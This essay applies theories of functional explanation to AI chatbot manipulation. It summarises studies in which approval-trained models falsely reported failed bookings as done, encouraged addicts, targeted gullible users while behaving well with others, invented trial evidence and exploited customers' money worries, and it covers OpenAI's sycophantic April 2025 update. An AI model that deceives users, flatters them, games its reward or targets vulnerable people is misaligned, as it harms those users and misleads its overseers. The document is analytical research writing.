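The American sociologist Robert Merton wanted to stop his colleagues from confusing people's reasons for a practice with its consequences. He called a consequence that the participants intend and recognize a manifest function, and one they neither intend nor recognize a latent function. The Hopi hold ceremonies to bring rain, so bringing rain is the manifest function. Merton argued that calling this superstition doesn't explain why the group does it. The ceremonies also bring people together regularly and strengthen their sense of being a group, which is a latent function. In a passage that *Sociological Theory* reproduces, he found the same idea in Émile Durkheim's work on punishment, which focused on the consequences for the community rather than for the criminal.

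Merton's two terms don't quite fit Wren, because from March the managers recognized an effect they had never intended. *Functional explanation in economics* (Jackson, 2002) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. People may set up or maintain an institution to fulfill a function they know, they may discover its function later and keep it on purpose, or they may never discover the function. Wren's guilt trips fit the second case, because the managers knowingly kept them after discovering their effect.

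Finding a practice's latent function doesn't by itself explain why the practice continues. The rain ceremonies may hold the group together but continue for some other reason, say because the elders enjoy them. In an essay in *Analytical Marxism*, edited by John Roemer (1986), the philosopher G. A. Cohen complains that Merton, in his classic paper, tends to treat the discovery of a function as if it automatically helped to explain the practice.

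### Benefits without a feedback loop

Jon Elster, a political scientist with an essay in the same collection, is stricter. It seems odd to explain something by an effect that comes after it. Elster answers that functional explanations apply to patterns of behavior, never to single events. The minutes Wren gains on Monday night can't explain Monday's guilt trip, but they can help explain Tuesday's if a feedback loop connects the two.

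Put together, Elster's conditions are that a behavior has an effect that benefits some group, that the people involved neither intend nor recognize this effect, and that the effect keeps the behavior going through a feedback loop. (The benefit and the loop come from the essay in Roemer's collection. Jackson cites Elster's earlier work for the case where people neither intend nor recognize the function.)

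*Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a set of seminar notes with an instructor's comments, includes a student's example of functional explanation that leaves out the feedback loop. The student cites the finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. The instructor answers that this is only a claim about an effect of breakfast. A functional explanation would have to show that doing well at school leads children to keep eating breakfast. The instructor also separates effects that somebody anticipated, which belong in an intentional explanation, from effects that actually occur, which belong in a functional one.

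Elster takes his own example of a missing loop from the historian Paul Veyne. The subjects of ancient rulers mostly accepted their submission. This suited the rulers, but on Veyne's account the acceptance was spontaneous and the benefit to the rulers didn't explain it. People who can't change their situation tend to adjust their attitudes to it, which psychologists call dissonance reduction. The rulers did nothing to produce this acceptance, and they could have stayed in power by force without it. It appeared exactly where it was useful because severe inequality both made people resign themselves and gave the rulers something to gain from their resignation.

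Something similar could be true of Wren. Lonely users may confide in it late at night, and a model that imitates the tone of a conversation may reply emotionally. Lonely users may also chat for longer anyway. Guilt trips and long sessions would then be correlated in the company's data, even if the long sessions played no part in why the guilt trips persisted.

### Explaining without a mechanism

Cohen thinks that people can give a good functional explanation before they know the mechanism. Suppose the factories in an industry keep getting bigger, and bigger factories produce more cheaply. If factories grow only where growth would cut costs, it is reasonable to conclude that they grow because growth cuts costs, even before anyone knows whether managers planned this or smaller firms went bankrupt. The explanation relies on something that was already true before any factory grew, that growth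 would make production cheaper, so it doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one.

Cohen supports such explanations with what he calls a consequence law. If A is the behavior and B is the benefit, the law has the form

If (if A, then B), then A

In words, the behavior occurs whenever it would bring the benefit. People accept similar reasoning elsewhere. Someone who knows nothing about oxygen can still be sure that a match caught fire because somebody struck it. Someone who has never heard of genetics but sees one insect species after another develop pesticide resistance will naturally conclude that the resistance develops because it protects the insects.

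Cohen agrees that a benefit alone isn't enough to explain something. He imagines ten communities that are close to collapse because they lack a religion. A prophet visits them all, but only one accepts his teaching, and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but it took one up because its members liked the prophet's looks.

Elster concedes that the consequence law is hard to fault in principle, and his objections are mostly practical. Large historical claims have too few instances to support a law (capitalism arose once), and he thinks looking for the mechanism is more useful than collecting more instances. A consequence law can also hold for the wrong reason, as in Veyne's example. A researcher can guard against this by filling in the steps that lead from the benefit back to the behavior. Filling in all of them produces an ordinary causal explanation, which is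 why Elster calls functional explanation second-best.

Someone who can't see inside Wren's company has to begin with Cohen's approach. She can compare apps, languages and subscription plans, and check whether guilt trips are common specifically where they would raise the score. Elster's objection that there are too few instances is less serious here, because software comes in many versions. Suppose guilt trips are frequent in apps that earn money by the minute and rare in otherwise similar apps that charge a flat yearly fee. If she sampled the farewells fairly, this is decent evidence that the benefit helps to explain the behavior.

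Cohen's kind of explanation is compatible with both design and emergence, so it is not evidence of a plan. He describes several ways a benefit could explain a behavior, which he calls elaborations. In a purposive elaboration, decision-makers see the benefit and act to get it. In a Darwinian one, firms expand for unrelated reasons, such as the prestige of a big factory, and competition favors those that expanded. In a case of self-deception, the benefit influences people without their fully admitting it. In each case, it would be true that factories grew because growth cuts costs. "Wren guilt-trips people because it pays" can likewise be true whether a writer planned the guilt trips or they emerged in training. An outsider can defend that sentence by Cohen's standard, but before saying that somebody intended the guilt trips, she should meet Elster's and show how the benefit leads back to the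 behavior.

Critics accuse Marxists of believing in conspiracies when Marxists say that a convenient arrangement is "no accident". Cohen's Darwinian elaboration is one answer, since it needs no conspirators. But he also thought Marxists were too sensitive to the charge, because powerful people do sometimes coordinate. In 1641, for example, English nobles and gentry defended the bishops for openly social reasons, since they doubted they could control the state without the church's help.

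### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Critics of institutions often skip all this and quote the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", which comes from Stafford Beer, a management consultant. Beer meant it as advice to start with how a system behaves when trying to understand it, because assumptions about good intentions are a poor guide. He saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. He also applied the slogan to his own life, concluding that the purpose of a noisy local train without a smoking carriage was to prevent him from working or smoking. He granted that such examples may be absurd, and that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to a system.

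The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2025 that the slogan is obviously false when taken literally. The purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is to cure as many as it can, and it fails with the rest because cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but that isn't their purpose. Alexander pointed out that nobody uses the slogan to argue that airlines exist to transport people. When he looked for real uses of it, he mostly found people declaring a system's worst side effect to be its true purpose.

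One of his readers distinguished three senses of "function": what somebody intended, what a process like natural selection favored, and what a part contributes to keeping a larger system going. The slogan leads to paranoid conclusions only if every function must be intended. Another reader defended the hospital example, arguing that costs and other pressures settle the cure rate at a certain level, and that the hospital will then seem to resist attempts to change it, even if nobody working there is happy with that level.

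Alexander also argued that purposes are useful for prediction. Someone allowed to assume that Iran's intelligence service is trying to keep Israeli agents out will predict its behavior better than someone who isn't. A reader asked whether that person would do better than a rival who thought the service cared mainly about suppressing dissent and giving jobs to loyalists, and little about Israel. The challenge is fair, but it replaces one list of goals with another, and the rival would still need evidence for those goals other than the service's failures.

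My favorite reply would be hard to improve on as a test.

It concerns a cat whose owner says she keeps it to catch mice. The cat occasionally catches one. If she goes on feeding it generously while mice chew holes in all her bags of rice, catching mice is probably not her main reason for keeping it. Her reaction to the cat's failure is better evidence than the failure itself. An investigator could similarly ask what Wren's managers do when the product falls short of its official aim of keeping users company without upsetting them.

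Elster's feedback loop helps separate the sensible part of the slogan from the part Alexander rejects. Passengers help keep New York's buses running by paying fares and complaining when a route closes, so carrying passengers is a function of the system. Emitting carbon dioxide isn't a function, because it doesn't help keep the buses running, and the city would still fund them if they stopped emitting it. Similarly, gaining extra minutes is a function of Wren's guilt trips only if those minutes cause the guilt trips to continue, and watching what Wren does won't show whether they do.

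### A loop made of software

Theories of selection in society have often lacked a mechanism that works fast enough. Elster objects that institutions rarely come close to a stable fit with their surroundings, because those surroundings usually change faster than the institutions can adapt.

A daily A/B test largely avoids this problem because it can pick a new winner long before most users change their habits. Reinforcement learning does something similar within a single model. In both cases, an engineer can point to the code through which the effect of one message makes similar messages more common, whereas Marx could not identify an equivalent mechanism for capitalism. Experiments have shown that such loops can teach language models to manipulate people even when no one asked them to.

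Suppose Wren also sends messages to users who have been away. At first, 1% of these messages are guilt-laden ("I guess you forgot about me") and the rest are neutral. Users click on 6% of the guilt-laden messages and 5% of the neutral ones. After each round, the software reweights messages in proportion to their click rates. If p is the guilt-laden share in one round, the share in the next round is

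p′ = 0.06p / (0.06p + 0.05(1 − p))

The neutral share has the same denominator, so dividing one share by the other cancels it. The odds of a guilt-laden message, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 each round. They start at 1/99, so after n rounds they are

p/(1 − p) = (1/99) × 1.2^n

| Rounds | Guilt-laden share | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 6% | 5.06% |
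| 25 | 49% | 5.49% |
| 40 | 94% | 5.94% |
| 50 | 99% | 5.99% |

Nobody chose to use guilt at any step. The software doesn't need a category for it, since reweighting each message separately gives the same result. A manager who watched only the overall click rate would see it rise from 5% to 6%, by less than 0.05 percentage points in any round.

Starting with far fewer guilt-laden messages makes surprisingly little difference. If they began at one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, they would reach half of all messages after about 50 rounds instead of 25. The size of their advantage matters much more. With click rates of 5.1% and 5%, reaching half would take about 230 rounds. Chance also matters when the numbers are small. If Wren sends ten thousand messages in the first round, only a hundred are guilt-laden, and they would be expected to get six clicks, compared with five for a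 hundred neutral messages. Chance will often reverse a difference that small, but almost never the difference between 600 and 500 clicks expected with a million messages.

The click rates also don't explain why guilt messages, rather than some other kind, became the most common. Jackson describes a similar weakness in functional explanations of institutions, because a different institution might have performed the same function equally well. If one message in ten thousand were initially a cliffhanger that users clicked 6.5% of the time, cliffhangers would overtake guilt messages after about 58 rounds. Until then, guilt messages would be more common mainly because there were more of them at the start.

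Cohen points out that if competition favors firms that happened to expand, lower costs can explain why large factories become typical of the industry, but not why any particular firm expanded. Clicks can likewise explain why half of Wren's messages are guilt-laden after 25 rounds, but not why anyone or anything first wrote "I guess you forgot about me". A model may have picked up the phrase from novels, or a copywriter may have written it hoping it would hurt. The reweighting would be the same either way, so a message that someone designed to cause guilt can spread without anyone deciding to spread it.

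### Three tests

One of the three tests the example suggests is whether the behavior fades when someone breaks the feedback loop. Suppose that after round 25 the company shuffles the click data, so that clicks no longer favor any kind of message, and replaces a tenth of the messages each round with fresh ones from the original source. The fresh messages are needed because switching off the reweighting alone would leave the guilt-laden share where it was, just as a model keeps its learned behavior when training stops. With them, the share should fall from 49% to about 7% over the next 20 rounds. If it stays near half, the fresh messages must be arriving guilt-laden, and investigators should look at how Wren produces them, for example at an instruction to sound hurt.

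If the guilt does fade, the loop was sustaining it. That doesn't rule out intent, because a manager might have set up the loop expecting it to select for guilt.

Another test is whether the behavior follows the metric or the alleged goal when the two diverge. Suppose critics say that the company wants users to become dependent on Wren, while the software counts clicks. Some users click on a guilt-laden message only to reach the settings and turn off notifications, so guilt raises their click rate but makes them less likely to become dependent. If guilt-laden messages become more common among these users too, the metric explains the increase better than the alleged goal does, although a careless planner might not have noticed that the messages were backfiring.

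The metric can also fail this test. Suppose Portuguese speakers click on only 4% of guilt-laden messages and 5% of neutral ones, and the software reweights their messages separately. The odds of a message being guilt-laden would be multiplied by 0.8 each round, and after 25 rounds fewer than one message in ten thousand would be guilt-laden. If such messages were nevertheless common in Portuguese, clicks couldn't have sustained them.

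A determined accuser can always defend the alleged goal by changing the time scale. She might say that losing some users now will make the others more dependent later. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, criticizes Marxist writers for similarly claiming that when the state acted against capitalists' short-term interests, it was protecting their long-term ones. Elster replies that a functional explanation can't rely on later gains in this way, because if a behavior survives only because of its effects, early losses should eliminate it before those gains arrive. He argues that only actors with intentions can accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

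A daily click test shouldn't preserve a message that loses clicks for three months and wins them back in the fourth, so if the message survives, somebody may have protected it. The same pattern is weaker evidence of intent in a system trained by reinforcement learning with a long time horizon, because training that scores a whole year of use can favor an early sacrifice that raises the yearly total, even if nobody planned it.

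### When somebody notices

The remaining test is whether anyone saw the effect and kept it. Experiments on the software can't settle that, so it takes evidence about people, such as the analyst's message in March, records of who opened it, and what they did afterwards.

Once the managers understand that message, Wren's guilt trips no longer meet the condition that nobody recognizes their effect. The software may run exactly as before, but the feedback loop now includes the managers. In January, only the guilt trips' actual effect on the metric helped to sustain them. By April, the managers also expect that effect, and the guilt trips are still there in May partly because the managers could stop them but prefer the result. This moves the explanation back toward intention, though it doesn't change how the guilt trips began.

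Cohen allows for such mixtures, using the sociologist C. Wright Mills's contrast between drift and thrust. Factories might drift toward a larger size under competition until somebody notices the savings and starts to expand them deliberately. Similarly, if Wren's managers copied the guilt-laden messages into another product, the influence would be designed in that product, even though the messages emerged unplanned in the old one.

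Doing nothing is harder to interpret. Managers who order a repair that fails have recognized the effect without choosing to keep it. They also have less to act on when a warning is vague than when a chart shows that guilt is the cause. That difference matters for OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, which the company released despite warning signs. It helps to compare how the same managers treat accidents that cost them money. If they took a week to fix unplanned rudeness that drove users away, but left the profitable guilt trips alone for six months, it is hard to attribute the delay to a busy schedule.

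Suppose instead that a manager suspects guilt explains the rise in evening use, and asks the analyst to leave the breakdown by message type out of future reports. The manager can truthfully say she never saw the figures, but she asked for them to be left out because of what she expected them to show.

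## Experiments in which models learned to manipulate unasked

Researchers who train their own models choose the objective, so they know whether anyone asked for manipulation. They can also rerun the training to see where a behavior came from, which outsiders can rarely do with a company's model. Since 2024, several groups have rewarded language models for results that sound harmless, such as a thumbs-up, a sale or a change of mind, and recorded how the models got them.

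### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training, and gave it four roles. As a life coach, it talked to people tempted by drugs, gambling or theft. As a booking agent, it tried to reserve tickets or tables using a tool that always failed with an error the user couldn't see. It also advised people considering something risky for the first time and answered political questions from people whose wording revealed their opinions.

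Another language model played all the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations, treated the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second. They used the updated chatbot in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it doesn't require users to compare two replies.

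In the first experiments, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds of training, the booking agent began telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The life coach encouraged addictions, and it helped a pharmacist with a lottery habit to plan how to take medication from work and sell it. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

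### Two users in a hundred

Most people who confide in a life coach presumably don't want help with stealing, so Williams and colleagues now gave most of the life coach's users profiles describing them as independent. These users rated honest advice highly. The gameable users had profiles describing them as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they preferred validation. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the rest properly. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the results, gives the example of Pedro, who is addicted to meth and worried about staying alert at work. The chatbot told him he needed a small hit to get through the week.

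An example with invented ratings shows why training can favor validating only gameable users. Suppose these users, who make up 2% of the total, rate validation 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates validation 3 and honest advice 7. Compared with a chatbot that gives everyone honest advice, one that validates everyone gains 4 points with the gameable users but loses 4 with the rest, so its average is 3.84 points lower. A chatbot that validates only the gameable users gains the 4 points and loses nothing, so it scores highest, provided that something in the conversation lets it identify them.

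Almost any difference between users can be enough for the chatbot to tell whom to target. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, their profiles differed only in favorite color, red for the gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the red ones faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, both kinds of user began the same way, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their responses. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

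### What targeting is worth as evidence

A reader who didn't know where those conversations came from would probably suspect a plan. The chatbot picks out the most suggestible people and tells them what they want to hear, but behaves well with everyone else, most likely including anyone sent to check on it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, although here there was no attacker and nobody told the chatbot to look for vulnerable users.

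So selective targeting doesn't show that anyone designed the manipulation. An investigator might once have thought such targeting twenty times as likely if someone had planned it as if no one had, but that likelihood ratio should now be much closer to 1 for a product that has information about its users and is trained to win their approval. If Wren's guilt trips turned out to fall mainly on lonely users, that would make them worse, and it would be evidence that the pattern isn't an artifact of interpretation, but it would do little to show whether someone designed them or they emerged from training.

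These experiments arguably had planners. Carroll says in his talk that the team chose user feedback partly because they intuitively expected it to produce more manipulation. They also decided which users were gameable and gave them recognizable profiles. As with Wren's session length, choosing a score while expecting it to produce manipulation is an intention about manipulation, but a team that sincerely wanted happy users could have run the same program with the same ratings and got the same chatbot.

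Some kinds of targeting would still suggest human intent. If Wren singled out users who were no more likely than others to stay when it sulked, a score based on session length wouldn't explain the choice, and it would make sense to look for an instruction.

### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues expected that mixing standard safety examples into the training data would reduce the harmful behavior, but it hardly declined, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The chatbot did score better on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. But those tests were already a poor guide to the harmful behavior, since the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were gameable.

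This affects what a company can claim not to have known. Wren's makers could run the usual tests, find nothing, and sincerely say they knew of no manipulation. A better check would examine the model's replies to the kinds of users it interacted with in training, but outsiders seldom have that data.

The more promising remedy used GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This helped in some settings. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead. It warned one user, who wanted tickets to an international film festival, that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring. Carroll calls this a game of whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each harmful behavior is removed, and the next version is harder to spot. The booking tool's error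 message may have contributed, because it included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had more success by changing the reward. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, arguing before a simulated juror from a fixed list of evidence. The original reward was how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction. After 100 training steps with a stubborn juror, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but with this penalty the models' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter. Without it, the smaller model's average effect on the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale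 from 0 to 1.

Explaining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped much less than penalizing them. The models sometimes used these tactics even when their written reasoning showed they knew the tactics were forbidden. The result for penalties also calls for some caution, because the same model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards. Given the booking agent's switch from lying to subtitles, some of the improvement may have come from getting past that one judge.

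### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made models compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each saw two versions and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to their source.

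The table below shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that a checking model flagged.

| Setting | Model | Gain | Flagged content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
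| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
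| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, while disinformation fell for Llama. The abstract also reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, but these results come from different models. The gain in votes is Llama's, and the two increases come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points.

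The labels are broader than they sound. "Disinformation" means any number that wasn't in the source, so it includes a bombing post that gives 80 deaths where the article said at least 78. "Populism" includes phrases such as "fight for the people", which many honest candidates use. The rise also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience's short biographies with bare demographic data, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

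It is also unclear whether the misleading content won the audience over. Llama's sales pitches gained about six points while misrepresentation rose by about a third of a point, so the additional misleading pitches couldn't account for most of the gain even if every one had won its contest. In Elster's terms, the feedback loop is missing. The falsehoods may only have accompanied a livelier style that customers liked.

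Wei and colleagues have better evidence of a loop. They compared thousands of simulated trials, adjusting for the strength of each case and the model's prompt, and found that misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change his mind, and invented evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading him. So were some honest tactics, including plain logical argument. The model was rewarded for persuading him by either kind, so training could favor whichever it found first.

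### Reruns with other models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the original scenarios with 11 models of different sizes, making half of the users in each scenario gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the life-coach scenario but more in the scenarios about risky decisions and politics. One difference is that the life coach received an explicit description of the user's character, while in the other two scenarios the model had to infer from the style of a message whether the user wanted validation.

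They also found that models could earn high ratings without doing harm, for example with a warmer tone or more personal advice, and many of the larger life coaches did so. The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the ten best of 160 conversations, so one unusually harmful reply that earned a high rating can enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that compares five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces replies the model already gives fairly often. A model that almost never encourages theft therefore has little chance to learn that doing so earns high ratings.

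*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The run was short, with few repetitions, and the paper warns against concluding that other training would be harmless. Optimizing for approval can produce manipulation, but the newer experiments make it hard to say that it always does. How readily it does depends on the model, the scenario and the training method. An investigator who blames Wren's training for its guilt trips should therefore test a setup like Wren's.

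### Whether the models meant it

Even if no human planned the manipulation, the model might have. Whether it did is the question of model-level intent. Williams and colleagues gave a trained life-coach model a private scratchpad and asked it to reason before replying. Its notes on Pedro seem to show intent, because they include a plan to leave out the drug's negative consequences and to "use language that makes it sound like a necessary evil". But the model also wrote that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful. Its notes nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

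These notes are weaker evidence than they look. The chatbot hadn't written any such reasoning during training, so the notes may be a justification for a habit it already had. The researchers also got vague answers until they used what they call a very extreme prompt, which asked the model to reflect on its reasons. Models' written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produces their answers.

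Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models acting as prosecutors could tell that their evidence was invented. They showed the models claims that models had made up and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the models more often accepted the inventions as true, and they did worse when asked during the trial than outside it. Some of the fabrications therefore look like errors rather than lies. But training the models to recognize inventions almost perfectly barely changed the number of forbidden tactics per trial, which suggests that recognizing a falsehood and refraining from it are separate skills.

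### How far simulated users limit the result

The experiments can't show how often any of this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure, they don't claim that their simulated users' ratings are typical, and some of their scenarios are plainly artificial. In the scenario about risky decisions, simulated users who take the risk always have a good experience and rate the chatbot accordingly. Real users may also know things that simulated ones don't. El and Zou point out that such users might penalize invented facts, and training on their feedback could then discourage models from making facts up.

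Experiments with real people partly fill the gap. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. The sales advantage carried over to humans, though the test didn't measure whether anyone was misled. Williams and colleagues cite work by Jiaxin Wen and others, who found that training on human evaluators' approval can teach a model to mislead them about whether its answers are correct. Of these results, Wen's is the closest to that of Williams and colleagues, but the stakes in Wen's study were lower.

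*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, in which 76,977 participants discussed political issues with 19 models. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate, although the researchers were aiming only for persuasion. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also used real people, but they measured how models with a hidden goal behave and didn't train any on the participants' reactions.

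None of these studies trained a chatbot on the ratings of real vulnerable people, which Williams and colleagues say would be costly and might be unethical. Still, the simulations show that training on approval can produce targeting without instructions, the most important point for attribution. They don't show how many real users reward bad advice, but a company with its own ratings could find out.

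### What people still decide

People chose approval as the objective in each of these experiments, and people would have to choose it in a product. Whose approval they choose is just as important. A model usually can't identify the paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's own messages and stored profile can reveal what works on her. People also decide whether the chatbot has a memory, which version to keep, and whether to release it. Williams and colleagues kept the version with the highest ratings, as they expect a company would. Some providers refuse certain uses. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's own service, it rejected their election task but accepted their sales and social media tasks.

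Since 2024, it has been harder to excuse developers who optimize for thumbs-up ratings without checking on vulnerable users, because they are now ignoring a published result. This matters on Marcia Baron's view that recklessness about the means is enough for manipulation. It is also relevant to the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings.

Targeting can also go beyond what a planner asked for. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first recorded which of two options a customer-service assistant recommended by itself, then used the system prompt to make it push the other one. In one example, a customer with very little money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight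 finances as a reason to take the voucher.

The basic instruction named only the option to promote, but 12 of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to support the sale. Among the nine open models, saying that money was tight raised the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no problem. The use of the customer's poverty is emergent here, since only the sales push was designed. With a stronger prompt, which told the assistant to reason about what the customer fears, both are closer to being designed. Two recent OpenAI models showed no such targeting, so giving a model something to sell doesn't always produce it.

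Models sometimes push an option unprompted, so Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell from a reply that an operator was behind the push. When the system prompt stated the operator's goal openly, their detector ranked an operator's push above a spontaneous one about 95% of the time. When the operator also told the assistant to hide the goal, this fell to 61% for open models and 53% for closed ones (guessing would give 50%). Training the detector on four kinds of goal prompt, including one that told the assistant to hide the goal, raised the figure for closed models to 84%, but an auditor can't count on having examples of how a particular operator hides its goal. Exploitation remained about as easy to detect as before, so an auditor could see from a transcript that the assistant had used a customer's money worries against him, but not whether the company had asked for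 the sale. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms make operators register their commercial goals so that auditors could check them.

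## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered users so excessively that OpenAI withdrew it within days. When one user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

Outsiders know more about this case than about most. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025),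 in The Wall Street Journal, added details from people who had worked on the model. Many of these employees are anonymous, so readers can't tell how close each was to the decisions.

The evidence favors different explanations at different dates.

| Date | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | OpenAI trains GPT-4o on users' preferences, and some staff warn against overdoing it | Emergent flattery, from an objective that some people had questioned |
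| Before April 24, 2025 | Users like the new version in tests, but the team responsible for tone doesn't | An effect that some employees saw and others discounted |
| April 27–28 | OpenAI withdraws the new version | Nobody in charge wanted flattery this strong |
| May to August | An earlier version that also flatters people is the default again | Knowingly kept, while OpenAI works on a repair |
| August to October | OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying users, and its chief executive says it harms some people | Knowingly kept, at users' request |
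| December | The chief executive asks for "better use of user signals" | Growth wanted, at a known risk of flattery |

### How the flattery got into the model

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its longer account, OpenAI says it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

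Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the two replies score

honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one when w is above one third. Suppose w starts at 0.20 and three separate changes each raise it by 0.05. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because the honest reply would still have scored higher each time, by 7.25 to 6.75. With all three changes, w is 0.35 and the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.05 to 6.95.

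OpenAI's explanation is plausible, especially since Williams and colleagues' chatbots readily learned to please simulated users. But the company called it an early assessment, and it didn't report the obvious counterfactual test of training the same update without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery goes away.

The explanation also makes the reliance on users' approval look newer than it was. According to Schechner and colleagues, ChatGPT had long shown users pairs of answers, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily with it were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Engineers therefore kept using the method for later updates, although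 some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

If that is right, someone had examined the objective at least in part. How much this matters depends on details the article doesn't give, such as whether the warnings mentioned flattery and who received them.

### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI tests a model on prepared material (offline evaluations) and then runs A/B tests with a small share of users. For the April update, the results of both looked good. None of the evaluations that could block a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

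OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, and published accounts differ on what the staff found. OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

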